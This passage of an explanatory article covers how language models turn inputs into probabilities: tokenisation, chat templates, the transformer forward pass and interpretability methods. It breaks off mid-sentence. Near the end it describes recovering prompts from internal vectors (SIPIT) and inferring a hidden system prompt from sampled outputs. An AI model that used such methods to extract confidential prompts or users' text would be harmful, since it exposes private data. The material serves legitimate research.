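# How language models turn inputs into outputs: formal and empirical accounts

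## A language model as a function from text to probabilities

A language model is a function that takes text and returns a probability for each unit of text that could come next. The large language models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini compute this function with a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters on a large body of text until the network predicts that text well. The parameters then stay fixed while the network is used to generate replies. To produce a reply, a program runs the network, picks one unit according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats these steps until the reply ends.

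The idea goes back at least to Claude Shannon's work on information theory in 1948. *The Simple Mathematics of Large Language Models* (Breeden, 2026) illustrates it with the words "The cat sat on the". A good model gives high probability to "mat", "floor" or "chair" as the next word and very little to "democracy".

### Tokens and context

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which come from a fixed list called its vocabulary. A token is often a whole word but can be a fragment, a punctuation mark or a single character. Breeden, for example, splits "unhappiness" into "un", "happi" and "ness". Using fragments is a compromise, because a list of every English word would be enormous and would still lack new words and names, while spelling everything letter by letter would make the sequences very long.

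Most developers build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) demonstrates the procedure on the string "abcababc". The most frequent neighbouring pair is "ab", so the procedure adds a new symbol d for it and rewrites the string as "dcddc". The most frequent pair is now "dc", and replacing it with a new symbol e leaves "ede". The string has shrunk from eight symbols to three, while the vocabulary has grown from three entries to five. On a real corpus the procedure repeats these steps many thousands of times, and most common words end up as single tokens. Breeden puts a typical vocabulary at about 50,000 tokens, but newer ones are larger. In OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss models, for example, the special tokens are numbered just above 200,000.

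The context is all the tokens that the network receives at one step, and the context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in. Baptista and colleagues give a window of 4,096 tokens, or several pages of text, for a Llama 2 model and up to 128,000 tokens for later models in that family. Text outside the window has no effect on the output.

### How a conversation becomes one sequence

The network receives a chat as a single sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* documentation emphasizes that models continue a sequence of tokens whether or not they were trained for chat. A chat template is software that joins the messages into that sequence and inserts special tokens to mark who wrote each one.

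OpenAI documents one such scheme, the harmony format, for its gpt-oss models. Each message opens with a special token and a header that names its role. Another special token separates the header from the content, and a final token closes the message. The roles are system, developer, user, assistant and tool. A system message holds settings such as the date and the amount of reasoning, while a developer message holds what most people call the system prompt, along with descriptions of the available tools.

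Suppose a user asks about the weather in Tokyo. The sequence then consists of the system message, the developer message describing a weather function, the user's question, and the opening of an assistant message. The model continues the sequence with some intermediate reasoning, then the name of the function and the argument "Tokyo" in a structured notation, then a token that halts generation. An ordinary program then calls the weather service, appends the result as tokens in a tool message, opens a new assistant message, and runs the network on the whole sequence again, including the earlier reasoning.

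Developers format model inputs differently. *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026), a design for embodied agents, places tool results inside user messages, and *Before They Can Solve* (2026) writes out entire agent runs with plain-text labels such as "User:" and "Tool Result:". The format matters because each model was trained on a particular one. Hugging Face shows two chat models that are built on the same Mistral model but use different markers, and warns that the wrong markers make performance drastically worse. If the opening of the assistant message is missing, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

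The surrounding software determines what the context contains, and it can leave things out. For example, OpenAI tells developers to drop the model's earlier reasoning once it has given a final answer. OpenAI also ranks the roles, so that system instructions override developer instructions, which override the user's. Nothing in the form of the function enforces this ranking, because a role marker is one more token in the input. The model follows the ranking only to the extent that training has shaped its probabilities that way.

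### The definition

Write $V$ for the vocabulary, $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ for the tokens and $x_{<t}$ for all the tokens before position $t$. A model with parameters $\theta$ is a map

$$x_{<t} \;\mapsto\; p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x_{<t}),$$

where the right-hand side gives every token in $V$ a probability and the probabilities sum to 1. The network does not produce them directly. One forward pass, a single run from the context to the output, ends in a raw score $z_v$ for each token $v$, its logit. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

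$$p_\theta(v \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u \in V} e^{z_u}}.$$

If the vocabulary contains only "mat", "floor" and "purple", with logits of 4, 3 and −2, their probabilities are about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.002. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three leaves them unchanged. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is always $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely.

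This function is too large to store as a table. With 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{47}$ possible contexts of just ten tokens, and almost none of them occur in any training text. The model therefore has to use the same parameters for every context, whatever its length, and an adjustment that improves the prediction after one sentence changes the predictions after others. In Breeden's example, training on "The cat sat on the mat" should help the model predict "The dog lay on the rug".

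The chain rule of probability extends next-token probabilities to whole strings:

$$p_\theta(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

This identity holds for any joint distribution, so it assumes nothing about language. For example, a model might give probability 0.5 to "Good" as the first token of its reply to a prompt, 0.25 to "morning" after that, and 0.5 to the special end token after both. The probability that the reply is exactly "Good morning" is then 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.0625.

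Each next-token distribution sums to 1, but the probabilities of all finite strings may sum to less than 1, as Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) show in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*. In one of their examples, the model generates only the letters a and b. As long as it has generated only a's, it adds another a with probability 0.7 and stops with probability 0.1; once it generates a b, it can never stop. The finite strings therefore have a total probability of 0.1/(1 − 0.7), or one third, and the other two thirds goes to text that never ends. Giving the end token a positive probability at every step does not guarantee that the total is 1. In another example, that probability is always positive but shrinks so fast that finite strings account for only about 0.70 of the total. Du and colleagues prove that the probabilities of finite strings always sum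 to 1 for transformers, the type of network behind almost all current language models.

A language model can be described by a single step or by a complete reply. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) uses the second description, defining a language model as a map from a prompt to a distribution over finite output strings. These are strings of tokens, and several of them can spell the same text. For example, a model could also produce "unhappiness" letter by letter. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) explains that the exact probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all the token strings that spell it. In practice, nearly all of that probability tends to fall on the standard split into tokens, so the usual shortcut of scoring only that split introduces little error.

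### The training loss as a code length

Training needs a number for how bad a prediction was. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In base 2 the unit is the bit: a probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit, 0.25 costs 2, and 1/1024 costs 10. The expected total over text from a source $p$ is the cross-entropy loss,

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\Big[-\sum_{t} \log_2 p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big].$$

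Baptista and colleagues derive the loss $L(\theta)$ from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The divergence of the model from the source is the expected value of $\log_2 p(x) - \log_2 p_\theta(x)$, which equals $L(\theta)$ minus the entropy of the source. The entropy does not depend on $\theta$, so lowering the loss is equivalent to reducing the divergence. The loss cannot fall below the entropy, and equals it only when the model's probabilities match those of the source.

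The source distribution $p$ is open to interpretation. Baptista and colleagues define it by all the text on Earth, and training approximates it from a large subset of that text. But developers filter the subset, remove duplicates and adjust the proportions of prose, code and mathematics to raise benchmark scores. The distribution that a model approximates therefore depends partly on the developers' choices.

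The loss is also the length of a compressed file. Arithmetic coding, a compression method from the 1970s, represents a whole message by a single number between 0 and 1. For the reply "Good morning", the coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. The model gave "Good" a probability of 0.5, so the coder keeps half of the interval, say from 0 to 0.5. "Morning" had 0.25, so it keeps a quarter of that, from 0 to 0.125. The end token had 0.5, and the coder keeps the upper half, from 0.0625 to 0.125. The numbers in this last interval are exactly those that begin 0.0001 in binary, so the four digits 0001 identify the message. A receiver with the same model can repeat the subdivision, check which part contains the number at each step, and recover the text exactly.

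The width of the final interval is the probability of the string, 0.0625, so encoding it takes $-\log_2 0.0625 = 4$ bits. In general the width is the product of the conditional probabilities, so the number of bits needed is the sum of their negative logarithms, which is the loss on that text. When the intervals do not line up as neatly as in this example, the code can be slightly longer, but with exact arithmetic the excess is at most about one bit for the entire message, according to *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023). Minimising the cross-entropy loss is therefore the same as minimising the expected size of the compressed text. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) recounts that Schmidhuber and Heil were compressing text with a neural next-character predictor in the 1990s. Any compressor also defines a predictor, in which a continuation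 counts as probable if it adds few bits to the compressed file.

Delétang and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model trained mostly on text, as a compressor. They used one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech, cut into pieces of 2,048 bytes. Chinchilla compressed the text to 8.3% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for the general-purpose compressor gzip, which was given the whole file at once. It compressed the images to 48.0% and the speech to 21.0%, according to the paper's results table (the abstract gives 43.4% and 16.4%). Both sets of figures are better than those for the specialised formats, 58.5% for PNG on images and 30.3% for FLAC on speech. Small transformers trained only on Wikipedia compressed Wikipedia well but made the image and speech files larger, so not every text predictor can match Chinchilla's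 results.

These rates exclude the model, which the receiver also needs. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, and counting it brings the compressed gigabyte of text to about 140 times its original size. The mathematical equivalence still holds, but the model's size weakens any claim that it has found a short description of the data. Delétang and colleagues also point out that a low loss does not guarantee good generated text. The loss measures each prediction on existing text, whereas a model generating text must continue from its own output, where small errors accumulate.

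All of this describes a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token of existing text. The models in public products have also gone through post-training. One form of post-training, fine-tuning, keeps the same loss but uses a much smaller set of texts, such as sample conversations. Reinforcement learning changes the objective. The model generates replies, a reward function scores them, and training raises the expected reward while a penalty keeps the model near its starting point. The resulting model still maps contexts to next-token probabilities, but after reinforcement learning those probabilities are no longer estimates of how existing text would continue. The description of a model as a compressor of human writing therefore fits the base model much better.

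### Four questions about the function

Anyone who has a model's parameters can compute its output for any context, but a list of billions of numbers explains very little about the function. Suppose a model is given "17 + 25 =" and puts most of its probability on "42". People who ask for an explanation may want any of four things, and evidence for one often has no bearing on another.

Researchers may want a description of the function the network computes that is shorter than a list of its parameters. For example, they might describe a network as adding two-digit numbers, or as repeating sums that were common in its training text. These two descriptions predict different outputs for rare sums. Researchers test each description's behavioural fit by comparing its predictions with the model's outputs on inputs they didn't use to form the description. A good fit supports the description only for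 the kinds of input they tried.

Behaviour alone cannot reveal a network's internal steps, because a network that carries digits and one that looks up sums in a stored table could give identical answers. Identifying the steps requires causal intervention. In activation patching, for example, researchers copy an internal vector from a run on "17 + 35 =" into a run on "17 + 25 =" and check whether the answer moves from 42 towards 52. A correlation between a vector and the answer does not by itself show that the rest of the network uses that vector.

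Settling whether any network of this type could add numbers of arbitrary length in one forward pass requires a proof. The theorem of Du and colleagues, for example, covers every possible setting of a transformer's parameters, which no number of experiments could do. But a proof that some setting of the parameters performs addition does not show that training ever finds that setting, and many proofs assume exact arithmetic, which real hardware does not have.

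The last question, whether the model can be described as deciding on its answer, first requires a definition of deciding. Gross uses the standard definition, based on a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, probabilities for the next state given the action, and rewards. A policy is a rule that selects actions in each state. A language model fits this definition almost automatically, with the context as the state and the next token as the action, although it gives each action a probability, whereas Gross's policies pick exactly one. The easy fit is a reason for caution, because once the policy is fixed, the decision process becomes a Markov chain, a random process with no choices left in it. The same system satisfies both descriptions, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer either. To call the model a decision-maker in a stronger sense, one would have to show that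 a stable set of goals predicts its behaviour across many situations better than simpler descriptions do, and that intervening on whatever encodes those goals inside the network changes its choices to match. Some philosophers would require more than that, and no experiment settles what the requirements should be.

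## What happens in one forward pass

Almost all current language models compute their probabilities with a decoder-only transformer. This network keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the context. A stack of layers adds to these vectors, and the final vector at the last position determines the logits. Each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The network is called "decoder-only" because the original 2017 transformer, a translation system, also had a separate encoder for the source sentence.

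### From tokens to vectors

The network first replaces each token $x_t$ with a vector $e(x_t)$, called its embedding, which it looks up in a table that has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. These vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

"Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words, so the network also needs to know where each token stands. In the scheme that Hohm (2026) describes in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, it adds a learned vector $p_t$ for each position:

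$$h_t^{(0)} = e(x_t) + p_t.$$

Many newer models encode position during attention rather than in the embedding. Before the network compares a pair of vectors, it rotates each one by an angle proportional to its position. Rotating one vector by 7 steps and the other by 5 has the same effect on their dot product as rotating only the first by 2, so the effect of position depends on how far apart the tokens are, not on where they are in the text.

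### The residual stream as a running sum

Researchers call the vector at a position the residual stream. Every layer adds to it twice. First, several attention heads add information from the current and earlier positions, and then an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) adds the result of a calculation on that position's vector alone. Write $a_t^{(\ell,j)}$ for what head $j$ of layer $\ell$ adds at position $t$, and $m_t^{(\ell)}$ for what the MLP adds. After $L$ layers the vector is

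$$h_t^{(L)} = h_t^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_j a_t^{(\ell,j)} + m_t^{(\ell)}\Big).$$

Each layer adds to the vector rather than overwriting it, so whatever one layer adds stays available to all later ones unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such cancellation in MLP neurons whose output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights.

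The sum tends to grow from layer to layer, so each attention or MLP layer works on a rescaled copy. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$N(h) = g \odot \frac{h - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + b.$$

Here $g$ and $b$ are learned vectors, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With $g = 1$ and $b = 0$, the vectors (1, 3) and (11, 13) both become (−1, 1), so normalisation discards some information. Many recent models use a variant that does not subtract the mean.

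### One attention head, by hand

An attention head multiplies the normalised vector at each position by three learned matrices. The results are a query $q_t = W_Q N(h_t)$, a key $k_t = W_K N(h_t)$ and a value $v_t = W_V N(h_t)$, usually with far fewer entries than the residual stream (often 64 or 128). The head scores each position $s$ up to $t$ by the dot product of $q_t$ and $k_s$, and a softmax turns the scores into weights:

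$$\alpha_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{r \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad a_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts}\, v_s.$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in the query vector. Dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, so dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the softmax from putting nearly all the weight on one position at the start of training.

Take a head at the third position of a context, with $d_k = 2$ and the query (1, 0).

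| Position | Key | Query · key | Divided by √2 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 2 | 1.414 | 4.113 | 0.576 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.140 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.707 | 2.028 | 0.284 | (1, 1) |

Each weight is one exponential divided by the total of all three, 7.141. The weighted sum of the values is 0.576 × (1, 0) + 0.140 × (0, 1) + 0.284 × (1, 1) = (0.860, 0.424). The matrix $W_O$ then maps this pair to a vector with the same dimension as the residual stream, and the head adds that vector to the stream at position 3.

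This is a weighted average of a kind statisticians have used since Nadaraya and Watson proposed it in 1964. Shalizi (2023) makes the comparison in the notebook *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* and objects to the name "attention". Human attention is selective, whereas the softmax gives some weight to every available position. In the example, position 2 has a score of zero and still gets a weight of 0.14. However, the weights can come very close to selecting one position. If the query were (10, 0), position 1 would have a weight above 0.999, and the head would in effect copy its value.

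Elhage and colleagues separate an attention head's work into two parts. The attention score depends on the query and key matrices only through the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, which determines where information comes from. The product $W_O W_V$ determines what the head adds once the attention weights are set. Individual entries of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ mean little because rotating both matrices in the same way leaves every score unchanged, as Shalizi points out.

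No position uses later ones, so appending a token doesn't change the earlier vectors. Software therefore stores the keys and values from earlier steps and computes only at the newest position to generate the next token.

### MLP layers and mixtures of experts

Without an MLP layer, a position could only receive weighted averages of linearly transformed vectors. The MLP computes

$$m(h) = W_2\,\phi\big(W_1 N(h) + b_1\big) + b_2,$$

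where $\phi$ is a non-linear function applied to each entry. The simplest choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of $W_1$ belongs to one neuron, and the layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries.

A single neuron can detect when two inputs are present together. With input weights (1, 1) and a bias of −1, a ReLU neuron outputs 0 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), but 1 for (1, 1). A linear function that outputs 0 for (1, 0) and (0, 1) must also output 0 for (1, 1). When the neuron is active, it adds its column of $W_2$ to the residual stream. This is one way a network can add a fact about a person when their first name and surname appear together.

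Most of a transformer's parameters are usually in its MLP layers, and many large models now divide each of these layers into separate networks called experts. A small router multiplies the vector at a position by a learned matrix to get a score $r_i$ for each expert. Only the few experts with the highest scores, the set $S$, do any calculation. In a common version the layer adds

$$m(h) = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\, m_i(h), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{k \in S} e^{r_k}}.$$

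If a router that selects two experts gives four of them scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, it runs the first two and weights their outputs by 0.73 and 0.27. The selection is made separately for each token in each mixture-of-experts layer. Training sets the router's parameters along with the rest of the model's, and nobody assigns the experts subjects such as law or chemistry.

Suppose a model has 1.05 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them, or less than 5%, for any one token. Processing a token takes roughly as much arithmetic as it would in a 49-billion-parameter model. The hardware must still hold all 1.05 trillion parameters, since the model may use different experts for the next token.

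### From the last vector to the probabilities

After the final layer, the network normalises the vector at the last position $n$ and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

$$z = W_U\, N\big(h_n^{(L)}\big).$$

The entries of $z$ are the logits, and the softmax converts them into probabilities. The vectors at earlier positions affect this prediction only through what later attention heads have taken from them.

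Because the residual stream is a sum, the logits are also a sum, provided that the scale of the final normalisation is held at its value for that run. The embedding, each head and each MLP layer contribute directly to the logit of every token. Elhage and colleagues show that in a transformer with no layers, $W_U$ and the embeddings can at best approximate how often one token follows another, so that "Barack" raises the logit of "Obama".

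*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, an Anthropic note, breaks one such sum into its parts. The model is a one-layer transformer without normalisation, which can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". The embedding's direct contribution is largest for " Mrs", attention's for "ely", and the MLP's for "ATION". Only "E" gets a fairly high score from all three. Looking only at each component's strongest effect would therefore have suggested three wrong answers.

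### Features as directions

It would be convenient if each entry of the residual stream had a meaning of its own, but the architecture doesn't require it. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the vectors, along with every matrix that interacts with them, and get exactly the same outputs. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions that stand for a recognisable property. In this linear picture, a vector is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions,

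$$h \approx \sum_i c_i f_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. A later layer can measure that strength with a dot product. Word embeddings provide the classic illustration: Hohm gives the approximate relation that "Sushi" plus "Germany" minus "Japan" lands near "Bratwurst".

A model of the world's text would need many more features than the residual stream has entries. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has entries to carry their results. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store the extra features in directions that are not quite perpendicular. For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first is active, with strength 1, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5,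 and a ReLU sets the two negative values to zero. When the first two are both active with strength 1, their dot products are each 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works well only if few of the features that share a space are active at once.

Researchers look for these directions with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild each vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a collection of interpretability research, describes many interpretable features found this way in a one-layer transformer. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest effects are to raise the logits of the East Asian full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters.

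Elsewhere in the same model, the linear picture is harder to read. The researchers multiplied out every matrix product that connects tokens, positions, features and logits, turning 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million direct connections. The largest connection from "IN" to any next token goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. The researchers attribute this to interference, a side effect of passing many connections through a stream of 256 entries. Useful and harmful connections occurred at every size. Removing the 70% with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits) per token, but the remaining useful connections still outnumbered the original network's parameters. The researchers suspect that a better set of directions might give a shorter description, but their experiment can't show that one exists.

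Some properties also don't fit on a single line. The days of the week repeat in a cycle, and a straight line can't place every day next to both of its neighbors. A network could arrange the days in a circle, but that would take a plane rather than a single direction. The evidence so far supports directions as a good approximate description of many features, but it doesn't show that a network's whole state is a list of directions.

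### Reading and testing internal states

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's internal vectors. To find out whether a model given "17 + 25 =" represents the fact that the sum needs a carry, a researcher could collect vectors from thousands of sums and fit weights $w$ and $b$ so that

$$P(\text{carry} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

matches the truth. High accuracy on new sums would show that the vectors contain this information in a form that a linear function can extract. The network itself might never use it. A probe that fails rules out only the kind of code it can detect, and a very flexible probe may do the addition itself.

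The logit lens, which needs no training, applies the final normalisation and unembedding to the vector after an earlier layer, computing $\text{softmax}(W_U N(h_t^{(\ell)}))$ and skipping the remaining layers. If "42" ranks first after layer 20 of 32, the vector already favours the final answer. The method assumes that intermediate vectors encode information in the same way as final ones, an assumption that can fail badly in early layers. The Jacobian lens, a newer related method, uses derivatives to account for the later layers. Both methods read the state without testing its effects. The connection from "IN" to "utions", for example, looks important when read this way, but it only made predictions worse.

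Researchers ablate a head or a neuron by replacing its output with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and then measure the change in the loss. The tiny-model note reports ablations of single connections. One connection typically helped on some tokens and hurt on others, so it took the whole training set to tell whether certain connections were useful on balance. Ablation can also make a component look more or less important than it is. Setting a vector to zero may put the network into a state that no real text produces, and the resulting damage is then weak evidence of what the component normally does. If another component can take over, removing an important one may not change the loss.

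Activation patching replaces a vector with one from another real run instead of with zeros. For example, a vector from a run on "17 + 35 =" can be copied into a run on "17 + 25 =". Researchers often measure the effect as the logit of "52" minus the logit of "42". If this difference is −3 in the normal run on "17 + 25 =", +3 in the run on "17 + 35 =", and +1.5 in the patched run, the patch has closed 4.5 units of the 6-unit gap, or 75%.

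Such a result shows that the vector causally affects the answer for this pair of prompts. How much it explains depends on the vector's location. Replacing the last position's vector after the final layer always closes the whole gap, because nothing else feeds into the logits, so it reveals nothing about how the model adds. Replacing the output of one head in the middle of the network is more informative. Because these two prompts differ only in a tens digit, patching between them can't locate the components that handle the units digit.

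### Do different prompts give different internal states?

All these methods look for information in a vector, so they can find only as much of the prompt as the vector retains. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, any two different prompts within the context window almost surely give different vectors at the last position. A function that gives different outputs for different inputs is called injective. The result isn't obvious, because normalisation maps some different vectors to the same one and attention averages many vectors together, and either could make different prompts end in the same state.

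The proof treats the parameters as the variable. For two fixed prompts, the squared distance between their last vectors is a function of the parameters. If every part of the network is real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it around every point, this distance is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a line has no area in a plane. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing parameters that give the two prompts different last vectors. Randomly initialised parameters therefore have probability zero of giving both prompts the same last vector. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the same holds for all of them at once. Nikolaou and colleagues then show that a step of gradient descent can't map a region of parameters with volume into the zero-volume set where prompts share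 a last vector.

This explains why normalisation doesn't invalidate the result. Normalisation maps the vectors (1, 3) and (11, 13) to the same output, but two actual prompts would collide this way only if they produced vectors that differed in exactly this way. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) draws the same distinction: transformers are not invertible for arbitrary input vectors, but may be when the inputs must be real tokens. A model can still be deliberately built to have collisions by giving two tokens identical embeddings, so that any two prompts that differ only by swapping one token for the other collide.

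The assumptions leave out much of how developers build and train models. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the argument to smooth versions of common optimisers, but notes that it doesn't cover clipped gradients or low-precision training, both of which are common. A proof for mixture-of-experts models would need an additional step, because switching abruptly between experts is not real-analytic.

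Real computers also store numbers with limited precision, so some prompts must share a vector. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 65,536 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries about 17 bits, so a prompt of 4,000 tokens can carry nearly 68,000, which means there are more such prompts than vectors. Almost all of these prompts are random strings, however, so the count doesn't imply that two ordinary texts ever share a vector.

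Nikolaou and colleagues tested ordinary texts by sampling 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and other sources, and comparing the last vectors of about 5 billion pairs in each of several models. They counted a distance below $10^{-6}$ as a collision and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, appended every possible token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, by their count. They found no collisions there, or when they stored the model's parameters at 4 or 8 bits.

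Von Strauss reduced the precision of the internal vectors instead of the parameters, and still found no collisions at 8 bits but a small number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Distances between vectors grow with depth largely because the vectors themselves get longer; after correcting for length, separation stayed roughly constant across layers. For the hardest pairs, separation shrank as contexts became longer. These results suggest that collisions between ordinary prompts are very rare at normal precision, but the tests cover only a tiny fraction of possible prompts.

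Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from the vectors at every position of one layer. The vector at position 1 depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens until one reproduces it. It then uses that token to find the second in the same way, and so on. A prompt of $T$ tokens takes at most $T|V|$ trials, where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, and far fewer when gradients guide the search. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. Storing or leaking these vectors is therefore in effect storing or leaking the text. The theorem implies that the prompt can in principle be recovered from the last vector alone, but the researchers leave an efficient method to future work.

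If a model is injective, meaning that different prompts always produce different internal states, then a probe's failure can't be due to missing information. That conclusion is fair for exact vectors, but injectivity also makes successful probes less informative. A state that identifies the whole prompt contains every fact that one could work out from the prompt, including facts that the network never computes or uses. A causal test is still needed to show which facts the network uses.

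It also doesn't make the written output invertible. "What is 17 + 25?" and "What is 40 + 2?" can both produce the reply "42", and a reader who sees only that reply can't tell which question was asked. Most of the information is lost at the very end, when each token is drawn from a probability distribution. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) sketches a proof that different prompts almost surely give different distributions, even though the final step from vector to probabilities is not invertible in general. But the reader sees only the drawn tokens, and many other distributions could have produced the same ones.

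Many sampled answers reveal more about a hidden prompt than one does. Hu and colleagues consider a model that answers many queries under a hidden system prompt $s^*$. As with the training loss, the average loss of its answers under a candidate prompt $s$ is an entropy that doesn't depend on $s$ plus a divergence, which is zero when $s = s^*$. If different prompts give different distributions, then with unlimited data only the true prompt reaches the minimum. To test this, the researchers told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love a particular animal, had it generate 10,000 continuations of number sequences, and searched for a system prompt with a low loss on those numbers. Their method identified the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts, but it didn't recover the exact prompt. For cats, it returned a differently worded instruction to be an enthusiastic assistant who loves them. The average loss was 0.437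 under the recovered prompt, compared with 0.410 under the original and 0.516 under the model's default prompt.

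## How attention uses the prompt

Researchers have worked out, for some attention heads, which positions get most of the weight and how the network uses the information from them. The experiments below used models with at most 72 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for the largest current systems.

### Induction heads

Suppose a story mentions "Vera Lindqvist" once, and each name is a single token. When "Vera" appears again, a language model usually gives "Lindqvist" a high probability, even if the full name never appeared in its training text. Two attention heads in different layers are enough to do this.

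The head in the earlier layer gives nearly all its weight to the previous token. At the position of "Lindqvist", it adds a vector to the residual stream that encodes "the token before this one was Vera", and it does the equivalent at every other position. The head in the later layer, the induction head, computes its query from the current token and its keys from these added vectors. Its score for position $s$ is then roughly

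$$q_t \cdot k_s \approx u(x_t) \cdot u(x_{s-1}),$$

where $u(x)$ is a vector that identifies token $x$. The score is highest where the token before $s$ matches the current token. At the second "Vera", that is the position of "Lindqvist", so the head copies information from there and raises the logit of "Lindqvist". In general, the two heads continue "A B … A" with "B", whatever A and B are. Elhage and colleagues, who discovered induction heads in 2021, found them in two-layer transformers without MLPs but not in one-layer ones. With one layer, the key at "Lindqvist" can't yet contain anything about the token before it.

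Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to do a task from instructions or examples in the prompt without any change to its parameters. They defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must give attention weight to the token that followed the current one last time, and raise that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, the head can't rely on common phrases. Olsson and colleagues suspected that the same heads also do looser matching, in which the current token and the predicted next token only resemble the earlier pair.

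Olsson and colleagues drew their evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning from 34 transformers and more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, most of this improvement appeared during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. Changing the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time changed the timing of the improvement to match. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced the improvement. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational, and the researchers described their case as preliminary.

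*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the timing by analysing a simplified transformer on a minimal copying task. The paper proves that training keeps the parameters within a 19-dimensional space, and finds that three of those dimensions account for the formation of the induction head. The time until the head forms grows roughly with the square of the context length.

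Other experiments confirm that models depend on these heads to continue patterns. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance on synthetic sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

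### A circuit for choosing between two names

The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". An induction head alone would promote "the" instead, because "the" follows the only earlier "to" in the prompt. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, picks the right name. Across 100,000 such sentences, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, a difference that makes the right name about 35 times as likely.

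The researchers worked backwards from the logits with path patching. This is a form of activation patching that replaces only what one head contributes to a chosen later component and leaves its other effects alone. The replacement vectors came from sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar but remove any right answer. They found a circuit of 26 heads that carries out three steps:

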